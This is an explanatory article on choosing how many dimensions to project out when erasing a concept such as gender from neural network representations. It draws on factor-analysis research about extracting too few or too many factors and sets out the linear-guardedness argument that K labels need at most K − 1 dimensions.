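# How many dimensions to remove when erasing a concept from a neural network

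## Concept subspaces, projections and factors

Concept erasure means changing a neural network's internal representations so that a concept, such as a person's gender or a speaker's identity, can no longer be read from them. Most erasure methods treat the concept as occupying a limited set of directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and they delete those directions. Someone has to choose how many to delete, since removing too few leaves the concept readable and removing too many destroys information about other things.

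Removing one more dimension can make a concept much harder to detect. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports experiments that removed an unwanted attribute from embeddings, the vectors a network produces for whole documents, in a trilingual collection. After one dimension was removed, a linear classifier still detected the attribute with a score of 0.906, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing two lowered the score to 0.634, and searches of the collection found the right document more often than before. Removing many more dimensions gave little extra protection and made the searches worse.

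Choosing how many dimensions to remove is similar to a decision in psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits. Factor analysis, one of the field's main techniques, explains people's answers to many questions by a smaller number of unobserved traits, and the analyst must choose that number. Psychometricians have spent decades measuring what happens when analysts choose too few or too many. Their findings may or may not hold for neural networks, and checking requires some vocabulary from both fields.

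### Representations, concepts and probes

When a network processes an input, each layer turns it into a list, or vector, of d numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. The representation is a point in d-dimensional space. The standard version of BERT, an older language model used for tests in much of the erasure research, has d = 768. When BERT processes a short biography, researchers use one of the 768-number vectors it produces as a summary of the whole text. The individual numbers need not mean anything to a person.

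*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as a set of possible labels. In the biographies it studies, gender has two labels and profession has 28. The usual way to test whether a representation carries the labels is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the representation while the network itself stays fixed. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each of the representation's d numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "female" or "male" depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Because the weights form a direction in the representation space, much of the work on concept erasure is geometric.

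*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong with probes. A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, commonly the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. If 53.5% of the biographies share one gender label, a probe that ignores the representation can still score 53.5%. High accuracy also shows only that a probe can extract the information, which the network may never use.

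### Taking a subspace out

A concept subspace is the set of directions that some estimation method assigns to the concept. Erasing the concept then means removing whatever part of each representation lies in that subspace. The standard operation is the orthogonal projection

x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x

where x is the representation, I is the identity matrix, and U is a matrix with d rows and one column for each direction to remove. The columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The product Uᵀx measures how far x reaches along each of these directions, multiplying by U rebuilds the part of x that lies in the subspace, and the subtraction takes that part away.

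For example, in three dimensions, let x = (5, 5, 2) and let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the single column. The component of x along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so we subtract 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from x to get x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The component of x′ along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The edit makes this component 0 for every point, so a probe whose weights lie along u now gives the same answer for all inputs. Each edited point still has three coordinates, but all the points lie in a plane, so the edit has removed one dimension.

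Adding a second column, v = (0, 0, 1), to U gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 0), and all edited points now lie on a single line. The removed rank, the number of dimensions the edit takes out, is two, which equals the number of columns of U.

The edit depends only on the subspace that the columns of U span, not on the particular columns. For example, replacing u and v with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, roughly (0.42, 0.57, 0.71) and (0.42, 0.57, −0.71), changes the directions but not the plane they span, so UUᵀ and x′ stay the same. In general, if Q is any rotation within the subspace, then (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of two removed directions "was" gender.

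Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, erase a concept with an oblique projection, which subtracts along a slant instead of at right angles, to move the representations as little as possible on average. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, define the number of dimensions removed by a linear edit T as the rank of I − T, which covers both oblique and right-angled projections. They distinguish this from the number of rounds an iterative method runs, because one round with a multi-class probe can remove several dimensions.

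Papers also differ in which dimensions they count. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, write K for the number of dimensions removed, while Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, write r for the number kept. In a 768-dimensional space, K = 1 and r = 767 both mean that one dimension is removed.

### Leakage and collateral damage

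The two measurements that matter after the edit are leakage and collateral damage. Both require a new probe trained on the edited representations, because the edit may have been designed to make the old probe fail. Leakage is how well a new probe can still predict the erased concept. Collateral damage is the loss of information about anything else. Naowarat and colleagues call this loss interference and measure it as the error rate of a new probe for a second concept.

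Both measures are bounded, because a linear edit cannot add information to a representation. Leakage ranges from the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, at best, to the probe's accuracy on the intact representation, at worst. Collateral damage ranges from the error on the intact representation, at best, to the error of always guessing the majority class, at worst. The numbers below come from the experiment in which Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, with profession as the second concept.

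| Measure | Best case | Worst case | After erasing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage (accuracy on gender) | 53.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| Collateral damage (error on profession) | 25.3% | 70.0% | 26.5% |

So the erasure removed most of the gender information and barely affected the profession information. Leakage stayed slightly above its floor, probably because the experiment used separate data to find the subspace, train the probe and test it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that such methods guarantee protection on the sample used to fit the eraser, but not on new data.

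The same experiment shows that erasure depends on which dimensions are removed as well as how many. Naowarat and colleagues also estimated a one-dimensional gender subspace from the weights of an ordinary linear probe. It held the concept as well as the LEACE subspace did, with probes restricted to either scoring 99.3%. But removing it left leakage at 98.7%, almost unchanged, because the representation encoded gender redundantly and the probe's direction was only one of several from which it could be read. Both edits removed one dimension, so the difference in leakage came entirely from which dimension they removed.

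Measured leakage also depends on the class of probe used. In the word-embedding experiment in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), erasure cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Some collateral damage may be unavoidable, because no edit can remove one concept and leave another intact if the two are entangled in the data.

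### Why people erase concepts

Fairness is the oldest motive for erasing a concept. For example, a firm that screens job applications with a language model may want its decisions to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details such as a company's name and culture, and interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%. They instead found one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, and moved every input's activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This reduced the gap to below 2.5% in all cases, and typically below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

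The midpoint was a practical choice, because setting the component to zero had left some models unable to give valid answers in early trials. With either choice, every input ends up with the same value along the direction, so erasing each attribute removes one dimension.

Researchers also use erasure to test causally what information a network relies on, which a probe alone cannot show. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) read coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT with 92.3% accuracy, and the beginnings of phrases with 85.1%. When they removed the part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. When they removed the phrase information, it barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT seems to use the part-of-speech information but not the phrase information, at least at that point in the network.

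But the part-of-speech edit removed 264 dimensions, and removing that many might do harm whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control, and accuracy fell only to 89.7%. If an edit removes many more dimensions than the concept needs, damage from losing the extra dimensions may be wrongly attributed to the concept.

A third use is controlling a model's behaviour, and toxic language is a common target. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) first switched off the 500 individual components most associated with toxic text in two language models. Toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 and 0.04. The remaining components could still combine to produce toxic output, so Duan and colleagues projected the toxic subspace out of the model's weights. The method in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) changes the activations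 while the model runs, subtracting a fraction β of the part that lies in a k-dimensional toxic subspace. When β is below one, this shrinks that part rather than erasing it, so a probe could in principle scale it back up.

### The factor model

Suppose a questionnaire has six items, three about worry and three about sociability. People who agree with one worry item tend to agree with the other two, and likewise for sociability. Factor analysis accounts for this pattern by supposing that a few unobserved variables, the factors, lie behind the answers:

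x = Λf + e

Here x holds one person's six standardised answers, f holds that person's values on the factors, and e is noise unique to each item. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each item depends on each factor.

A textbook chapter, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, works through a numerical example of this case with six items. The first three items load 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor and zero on the second. The last three load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the second factor and zero on the first. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model implies a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between items one and two, and of zero between items one and four. Item one shares 0.9² = 81% of its variance with the first factor, and the remaining 19% is unique to the item.

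In practice, the analyst sees only the correlations and must choose how many factors to allow before estimating the loadings. Analysts usually base this choice on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the matrix's eigenvectors, and for six standardised items the eigenvalues add up to six. In this example, the two largest are 2.27 and 1.99 and the other four total 1.74, which suggests two factors. Real questionnaires seldom show such a clear gap, and analysts end up extracting too few or too many factors.

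After choosing two factors, the analyst can estimate each person's factor scores, which are the person's values in f. The scores cannot be calculated exactly, because six answers do not determine two factors and six noise terms. In the example, the estimated scores correlate 0.94 and 0.88 with the true factors.

The loadings are not unique either. Multiplying Λ by a rotation matrix gives new loadings that reproduce the correlations exactly as well, by the same algebra that made the columns of U interchangeable. Analysts use this freedom to find factors that are easy to name. In the chapter's example of eight body measurements, the unrotated factors are roughly overall size and height versus width, and a rotation of about 33 degrees turns them into "lankiness" and "stockiness". Rotation makes no difference when erasing the whole subspace, because both pairs of axes span the same plane.

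Principal component analysis looks similar, but its components are weighted sums of the observed variables and are meant to capture all of their variance, including the part unique to each item. A factor is an unobserved variable that the analyst assumes underlies the answers, and it accounts only for the variance the items share.

The two fields occasionally use the same equation. Duan and colleagues describe a language model's activations on toxic text as the sum of a part common to most text, a set of toxic factors with their loadings, a set of factors for context, and noise. Their toxic subspace is the span of the k columns of toxic loadings. A psychometrician who had estimated those columns would keep them, name them, score people on them, and treat the remainder as residual. Duan and colleagues delete the columns and use the model that remains. Both have to choose k, which raises the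 question of whether what psychometricians have learned about choosing it still applies when the subspace is removed.

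## What happens when factor analysis extracts too few or too many factors

Psychometricians use simulations to measure the error caused by extracting the wrong number of factors. They generate answers from imaginary respondents using a model with, say, three factors, then deliberately extract too few factors, such as two (under-extraction), or too many, such as five (over-extraction). Because they know the model's true loadings, they can check how far the estimates are from them.

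In most of these simulations, extracting too few factors does more harm than extracting too many. The size of the difference depends on how strong the factors are, whether they correlate with each other and the number of respondents, and under some conditions the difference disappears.

### The asymmetry between the two errors

In a doctoral dissertation, *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, Fava (1990) varied the quality of the simulated data before extracting the wrong number of factors. The loadings were 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, so an item shared 64%, 36% or 16% of its variance with its factor. The samples had 75, 150, 225 or 450 respondents, and each factor had 4, 6 or 12 items. Fava analysed the data with both principal component analysis and maximum likelihood factor analysis, which finds the loadings that make the observed data most probable.

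Extracting too many factors made the solutions worse, but when the loadings were 0.6 or 0.8, the solutions lost little information, even with the largest number of surplus factors Fava tried. Extracting too few was much more harmful. The solutions lost a lot of information when one factor was missing, and more with each additional missing factor.

Fava also looked for conditions that protect against each error. Strong loadings helped most to keep over-extracted solutions stable, followed by larger samples and more items per factor. None of them consistently protected under-extracted solutions. A researcher can therefore limit the effects of surplus factors by writing better items or recruiting more people, but neither reliably makes up for a missing factor.

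Fava and Wayne Velicer, the dissertation's supervisor, published a paper on over-extraction in 1992 and one on under-extraction in 1996. *Common factor analysis versus principal component analysis* (De Winter and Dodou, 2016) summarises both. In the 1992 paper, people's factor scores and component scores still correlated 0.97 when the analysis had nine surplus factors. This correlation measures how well the two methods agree, so it could stay high even if both sets of scores became less accurate. The paper did find that over-extraction made the scores worse within each method. The 1996 paper concluded that under-extraction is a much more severe problem than over-extraction, and that it affects factor analysis more than component analysis.

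### How a missing factor distorts the others

Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch (1996), in *Effects of under- and overextraction on principal axis factor analysis*, studied both errors in another widely used version of factor analysis. O'Connor (2000), in *SPSS and SAS programs for determining the number of components*, describes the consequences, drawing on their paper and an earlier one. Extracting too few factors forces the items into too small a space, so the analyst loses some factors, others fuse into one, and the loadings of the remaining factors contain more error.

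Suppose again that a questionnaire measures worry and sociability, but now each of its six items loads 0.8 on its own factor and the two factors correlate 0.5. Two worry items then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a worry item and a sociability item correlate 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. If an analyst extracts only one factor, a single set of loadings has to fit both correlations. The best fit is a loading of about 0.67 on all six items, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between every pair, too low within each trait and too high between them. The resulting factor fuses the two traits, so a person's score on it goes up with either.

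When the factors are uncorrelated and one is stronger, as in the textbook's version of this questionnaire, a one-factor solution fitted to enough data reproduces the worry loadings exactly and gives the sociability items loadings of zero. The analyst misses the sociability factor but still measures worry correctly.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, re-examine a well-known case of fusing. In 1967, J. Scott Armstrong invented an analyst called Tom Swift, who takes 11 measurements of each of 63 metal boxes. All 11 depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift runs a component analysis and keeps three components. Thickness (0.94) and width (0.74) both load on the first, along with volume, weight and surface area. Swift struggles to name this component because its measurements do not seem to have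 much in common, and settles on "compactness". When he keeps four components instead, thickness and width load on separate components, at 0.96 and 0.90.

Thickness and width were also the most strongly correlated of the three box dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by Armstrong's recipe and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. This fits the questionnaire example, where the traits fused because they were correlated.

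Swift's three components explained 90.7% of the variance but missed some of the dimensions, so a high percentage doesn't show that an analysis has found them all. The correlations left over after fitting are more informative. In the questionnaire example, fitting one factor would leave correlations of about 0.19 between questions on the same trait and −0.13 between questions on different traits, a clear sign that one factor is too few.

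Armstrong used the boxes to argue that factor analysis can mislead, and Preacher and MacCallum disagree with much of his argument. Swift used components instead of factors and forced them to be uncorrelated. Many of the measurements were also products of the dimensions, such as volume, although factor analysis assumes that measurements depend linearly on the factors. Density and cost per pound never separated, even with four components, but each had too few measurements to define a distinct factor. The case illustrates fusing well, but probably no factor analysis of those 11 measurements could have recovered five factors.

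### How a surplus factor divides a real one

Now suppose the answers come from a single factor, worry, and the analyst extracts two. With unlimited data, the second factor would have nothing to explain. But any real sample contains some accidental correlations, and the second factor fits those. O'Connor notes that such factors often have only a few high loadings, and that researchers may treat these trivial factors as important.

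A surplus factor can also split a real one, usually during rotation. Varimax, the most common rotation method, turns the axes to make each factor's loadings either large or close to zero. It rotates the noise factor along with the real ones, so it may move part of a real factor onto the noise axis. For example, an item that loads 0.8 on worry and zero on the noise factor will load 0.69 and 0.40 after a turn of 30 degrees. If some worry items end up loading mainly on one factor and the rest on the other, the analyst may report two kinds of worry where the model had only one.

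The squares of the new loadings add up to 0.64, the same as 0.8², so the item shares as much variance with the two factors together as it did with worry alone. This helps explain why over-extraction loses so little information. The real factor still lies, at least approximately, in the space that the estimated factors span, and a better rotation would recover it. Under-extraction leaves too few dimensions to hold all the real factors, so no rotation can recover them all.

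Part of this argument holds exactly for component analysis, where, as De Winter and Dodou point out, extracting more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged until the analyst rotates them. Factor analysis, however, re-estimates every loading when the number of factors changes, so a surplus factor can disturb the others even before rotation.

### Both errors in one experiment

De Winter and Dodou's own simulations let us quantify the two errors. Their baseline model had three uncorrelated factors and 18 items, with six items loading 0.6 on each factor. They drew 10,000 samples of 50 respondents for the baseline and for each of 19 variations, including some where they extracted the wrong number of factors. They then correlated the estimated loadings on each factor with the true ones and averaged the results across factors.

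The table gives these correlations for both methods. The last two columns give the standard deviation across samples of the loadings estimated by factor analysis, first for loadings that should be well above zero and then for those that should be zero.

| Factors extracted (true number: 3) | Factor analysis: correlation with true loadings | Component analysis: correlation with true loadings | Variation in nonzero loadings | Variation in zero loadings |
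|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.125 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.121 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.142 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.162 | 0.131 |

With factor analysis, extracting two factors too many lowered the correlation by 0.023, and extracting two too few lowered it by 0.079. These differences are less trivial than they look, because every true factor had several large loadings and many zeros, and even a fairly poor estimate would correlate highly with such a factor.

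The last two columns fit the mechanisms described above. With too few factors, the loadings that should have been zero became unstable, as expected if items from the missing factors were loading on the remaining ones. With too many, those loadings were as stable as with the correct number, but the nonzero loadings varied more. The average nonzero loading also fell slightly, from 0.594 with three factors to 0.573 with five, as splitting would cause.

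The rows are not perfectly comparable, because de Winter and Dodou made the omitted factors weaker than the ones they kept. In the one-factor case, the kept factor had loadings of 0.6, as in the baseline, so the comparison is reasonably fair. In the two-factor case, the kept factors had loadings of 0.7 and 0.5, so some of the loss may come from the weaker kept factor rather than from the missing factor.

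The measure also omits part of the harm from extracting too few or too many factors. It scores only the factors the analyst kept, so it does not count the complete loss of a missing factor. It adds no penalty when a researcher names a surplus factor and builds a theory on it.

Component analysis lost more accuracy than factor analysis with surplus dimensions. With two of them, its correlation fell by 0.049, about twice the drop for factor analysis. De Winter and Dodou report that Lawrence and Hancock also found in 1999 that over-extraction distorted component loadings more than factor loadings. A likely reason is that a component can consist almost entirely of the variance unique to one item, whereas a factor needs at least two items that share variance.

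Unique variance also inflates component loadings when the number of dimensions is correct. If each factor has n items, all with a true loading of l, the expected component loading is √(l² + (1 − l²)/n). For a true loading of 0.6, this gives 0.68 with six items per factor and 0.76 with three. The correlations in the table don't show this inflation, because raising all the large loadings by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged.

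In simulations, Fava found that extracting too few factors damaged factor analysis more than component analysis, whereas de Winter and Dodou found that component analysis was less accurate. Their results may differ because Fava examined how the solutions changed within each method, while de Winter and Dodou compared both methods with the true factor loadings, a standard that naturally suits factor analysis. In both studies, extracting too few factors harmed both methods more than extracting too many.

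### Where over-extraction does real damage

Fava's reassuring result about surplus factors held for loadings of 0.6 and 0.8 but not for loadings of 0.4. Two items that load 0.4 on the same factor correlate only 0.16. In a sample of 75 people, two unrelated items will show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. A questionnaire with two uncorrelated factors and four items on each has 16 pairs of unrelated items, so on average nearly three of those pairs will look at least as strongly related as two items on the same factor should. A surplus factor then has plenty of noise to fit, and the real factors are hardly more distinct than that noise.

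A larger sample helps a great deal. With 450 respondents, unrelated items would show a correlation that large less than one time in a thousand. Stronger loadings also help. Two items that load 0.8 on the same factor correlate 0.64, and unrelated items would almost never correlate that strongly by chance, even with only 75 respondents. Over-extraction is therefore dangerous when the loadings are weak and the sample is also small.

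De Winter and Dodou also found that estimated factor loadings correlated more strongly with the true ones when the true loadings were larger. Across all 20 cases, the average correlation was 0.710 with typical loadings of 0.45, 0.881 with loadings of 0.6, and 0.952 with loadings of 0.75. These averages include cases with the correct number of factors, so they show that weak loadings are bad for factor analysis in general, but not that they make surplus factors more harmful.

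Over-extraction can also make factor analysis fail. Sometimes the estimates imply that an item shares more than 100% of its variance with the factors, which is impossible. In the samples of 50, this happened 9.0% of the time with one extra factor and 25.7% of the time with two. Even with 200 respondents, two extra factors produced impossible results in about 20% of samples. Maximum likelihood estimation failed more often, in 86 to 89% of samples in three over-extraction cases.

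De Winter and Dodou discarded these failed solutions, so the accuracy figures in the table describe only the samples where factor analysis worked. This probably did not make over-extraction look much better than it is. With two surplus components, component loadings correlated 0.878 with the true ones in the samples where factor analysis had failed and 0.875 in the others, so the discarded samples do not seem to have been unusually difficult. Still, an analyst who gets an impossible result has no usable solution, and the accuracy figures do not reflect that. Some methodologists, though, see these failures as a useful warning that the model is wrong.

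### Where a missing factor does little damage

In some of de Winter and Dodou's simulations, extracting too few factors did almost no harm when the sample was large. When they raised the sample size from 50 to 50,000, the loadings on the factors they kept correlated above 0.99 with the true loadings, even with one or two factors missing. The factors in these simulations were uncorrelated and the missing ones were weaker, as in the example where the analyst loses sociability but still measures worry correctly.

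De Winter and Dodou got a very different result when they extracted only one factor from three that correlated 0.5 with each other. The correlation with the true loadings was about 0.23 for both methods, even with 50,000 respondents. They left the case out of their main results because the values were too low to be meaningful. Half of each factor's items had loadings of 0.8 and half had 0.4. A factor that distinguished strong items from weak ones, but ignored which trait they measured, would correlate 0.22 with the true loadings. So the three factors had merged almost completely, and more data could not separate them.

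The strength of the missing factor also matters. If two uncorrelated factors are equally strong and the analyst keeps one component, the data don't favour either factor over a mixture of the two. De Winter and Dodou note that the smallest sampling error can then completely change the component's direction. They add that Velicer's group mostly simulated uncorrelated factors with nearly equal loadings. This may be why Fava found such large losses when just one factor was missing, while de Winter and Dodou, who omitted only weaker factors in their uncorrelated cases, found almost no loss in very large samples.

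*Awareness Is Bliss* (2022) describes a more realistic case in which a missing factor does little harm. Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. This affects answers to all the items, so it acts as an extra factor alongside the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. The study simulated such data and analysed them without extracting the acquiescence factor. The typical error in the remaining loadings was often below 0.1. For 12-item questionnaires measuring one trait with 250 respondents, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.091. An error of 0.09 would turn a loading of 0.60 into 0.51 or 0.69, which would rarely change how anyone interpreted the item.

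This does not overturn Fava's finding, since acquiescence is a response habit and not a second trait of similar strength. But it shows that the damage depends on which factors are missing as well as how many. Leaving out a minor influence on the answers is less serious than leaving out a strong trait that correlates with the others.

Real questionnaires probably always have some minor factors that the analyst leaves out. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) note that many methodologists doubt that a true factor model exists in most circumstances. If one did, it would probably be infinitely complex. By that standard, every practical analysis extracts too few factors, and simulations have a correct number only because researchers chose it in advance.

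One of de Winter and Dodou's variations comes closer to this situation. They added 200 minor factors that together explained 20% of the variance, and extracted only the three main ones. In samples of 50, the factor loadings correlated 0.846 with the true ones, compared with 0.914 without the minor factors. The correlation reached only 0.959 even with 50,000 respondents. Omitting the minor factors therefore reduced accuracy even in very large samples, though modestly compared with merging three correlated traits.

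### How often each error happens

Keeping too many factors seems to be the more common error as well as the less harmful one. *Choosing k*, a guide to the ackwards software package for factor analysis, describes it as the most common mistake in simulation studies. *Risky Business* reached a similar conclusion for survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". It applied commonly used methods to 2,400 simulated datasets and found that they very often gave too many dimensions.

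A popular rule, which keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds one, is partly responsible. According to O'Connor, it typically gives too many factors and only sometimes too few. Teaching notes from East Carolina University suggest that it may have survived decades of criticism because it is the default in SPSS, a widely used statistics package. But the direction of the error depends on the type of analysis. With four true factors and 200 respondents, *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* found that the rule overestimated the number in component analysis but tended to underestimate it in factor analysis. The rule also led Tom Swift to keep only three components.

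In de Winter and Dodou's samples of 50, two missing factors reduced accuracy about 3.4 times as much as two surplus ones. If those figures were typical, analysts would have to extract too many factors about 3.4 times as often as too few before over-extraction did more damage overall. The ratio would be different for other samples and loadings, and much higher for strongly correlated factors. So over-extraction isn't the more important error to avoid just because it is more common.

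Surplus factors are also relatively easy to spot. *Choosing k* advises analysts to compare solutions with different numbers of factors and look for factors that have only one or two strong loadings, or whose scores correlate almost perfectly with those of a factor in the smaller solution. Such a correlation suggests that the larger solution has merely split that factor. The guide recommends extracting one or two more factors than the usual methods suggest, to see where the splitting starts. If the last factors are fragments, the analyst can return to the smaller solution without losing anything.

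## The case for removing as few dimensions as the labels require

For linear probes, the number of labels a concept has determines how many dimensions to remove. Factor analysts have to estimate the number of factors because they can't observe factors directly, but concept erasure starts from known labels. If a concept has K labels, removing K − 1 well-chosen dimensions is always enough to stop linear probes from doing better than guessing on the data used to choose those dimensions. Gender, with two labels, needs one dimension, and the 28 professions in the biographies need at most 27. Removing more gives no further protection against linear probes and can only destroy other information, so on this view the edit should remove no more than that.

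### Why K labels need at most K − 1 dimensions

"Guessing" here means ignoring the representations and always predicting the labels in their overall proportions. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), a dataset counts as guarded if no linear classifier achieves a lower loss than guessing does. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises.

Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that a dataset is guarded, meaning that no linear probe can predict the class better than a constant guess, exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Equal means are enough because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so its average output is the same for every class. Since the usual losses are convex, a probe that gives this average for every input has an expected loss no higher than the original probe's.

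Equal means are also necessary. Start from the best constant guess, with all the probe's weights at zero. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class j is

pⱼ(μ − μⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of inputs in class j, μⱼ is their mean representation and μ is the overall mean. If μⱼ differs from μ, the slope isn't zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss and the probe beats guessing.

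Reversing the sign of the same expression gives the cross-covariance, the matrix of covariances between representation coordinates and concept labels. If we code the labels as K columns of zeros and ones, with one column per class, column j of the cross-covariance is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). The matrix is therefore zero exactly when all the class means are equal.

A linear edit multiplies every column of the cross-covariance by the same matrix. To guard the concept, it must turn all the columns into zeros, so it has to remove the whole space they span, whose dimension is the rank of the cross-covariance. The K columns add up to zero, because the overall mean is the weighted average of the class means. Each column is therefore minus the sum of the others, so the rank is at most K − 1.

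For example, suppose a collection has equal numbers of English, French and German documents, with mean embeddings (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The overall mean is (1, 1, 1), and the columns are one third of (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). The last column is minus the sum of the other two, so two is the smallest number of dimensions whose removal makes the three means coincide.

Here, "guarding rank" means the smallest number of dimensions that must be removed to meet a stated standard of protection against a stated class of probes. For linear probes and the standard above, it equals the rank of the cross-covariance. It can be lower than K − 1 if the class means line up. For example, three classes with means (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) need only one dimension removed. Belrose and colleagues also extend the result to numerical concepts, provided the probe is a linear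 regression with squared-error loss. Erasing age in years would then take one dimension, however many ages occur in the data.

### Finding the right directions

The idea grew out of work on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction of its weights, and repeats until new classifiers fail. The method needed many rounds because several directions can each partly capture the same concept.

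In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues searched directly for the best projection with a method called RLACE. They framed the search as a game in which one player removes a fixed number of dimensions and the other trains the best linear predictor on what remains. The first player tries to maximize the predictor's loss. When the predictor is a linear regression, the best single dimension to remove is the direction of the covariance between the representations and the labels. After that, no linear regression on the representations can do better than one that ignores them.

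For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, they had to search for a solution numerically. In all their experiments, which used concepts with two labels, they found a single dimension whose removal was enough. The table shows the results of erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies and then training new linear classifiers on the erased representations.

| Method | Dimensions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
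|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.2% | 79.2% |
| RLACE | 50 | 53.2% | 76.7% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| INLP | 50 | 52.0% | 71.3% |
| Always guessing the majority class | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

RLACE reduced gender accuracy to chance by removing one dimension. Removing another 49 gave no extra protection and lowered profession accuracy by 2.5 points. INLP also reduced gender accuracy to chance with 50 dimensions removed, but it lowered profession accuracy by 8.6 points. RLACE also worked on raw images of faces, where removing one dimension out of 2,500 kept a linear classifier within a percentage point of chance at detecting whether someone was smiling or wearing glasses.

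Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, introduced a simpler way to find the direction, called mean projection. It subtracts one class's mean representation from the other's and projects out the difference. With K classes, it projects out K − 1 such differences. They tested it on embeddings of feminine, masculine and neutral words, where chance accuracy is 33.3%. Two mean projections reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.2%, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. INLP needs more rounds partly because the classifier it trains, a support vector machine, depends mostly on the points near the boundary between classes, while a mean uses every point.

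Spectral removal, from Shao, Ziser and Cohen's *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the labels, then removes the top k. The rank of the matrix is the upper limit on k. Below that limit, Shao and colleagues stop removing directions once the next singular value is small enough compared with the largest.

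One of their results seems to contradict the theory. When they erased gender from word embeddings, gender was still perfectly readable after they removed one dimension, and accuracy fell to 50.2% only after they removed two. A likely explanation is that the data were not centred, in which case the extra dimension had nothing to do with gender. Their formula assumes that the representations have mean zero. If instead the two classes have means (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the labels take up two columns, then without centring the top direction is (1, 0), which the classes share, and the direction that separates them comes second. Subtracting the overall mean leaves only the separating direction.

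### Removing one dimension with a smaller change

Mean projection, spectral removal and RLACE all use orthogonal projections. LEACE removes the same number of dimensions as full spectral removal but changes the representations less:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The whitening matrix W rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and each has variance one. P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the cross-covariance's columns after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE centres and whitens x, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts this part back to the original scale, and subtracts it from x. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit guards the concept with a smaller average squared change.

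For example, a representation might have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean zero and variance one. Their correlation is 0.5, and only x₁ covaries with the concept. The orthogonal edit replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂), so its expected squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 1.00.

LEACE replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.5x₂, x₂). The new first coordinate is the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂, and it doesn't covary with the concept because x₂ doesn't. The expected squared change is the average of (x₁ − 0.5x₂)², which is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. With either edit, all the edited points lie on a line, so the removed rank is one. The change LEACE makes shrinks as the correlation grows, and at a correlation of 0.9 it would be only 0.19.

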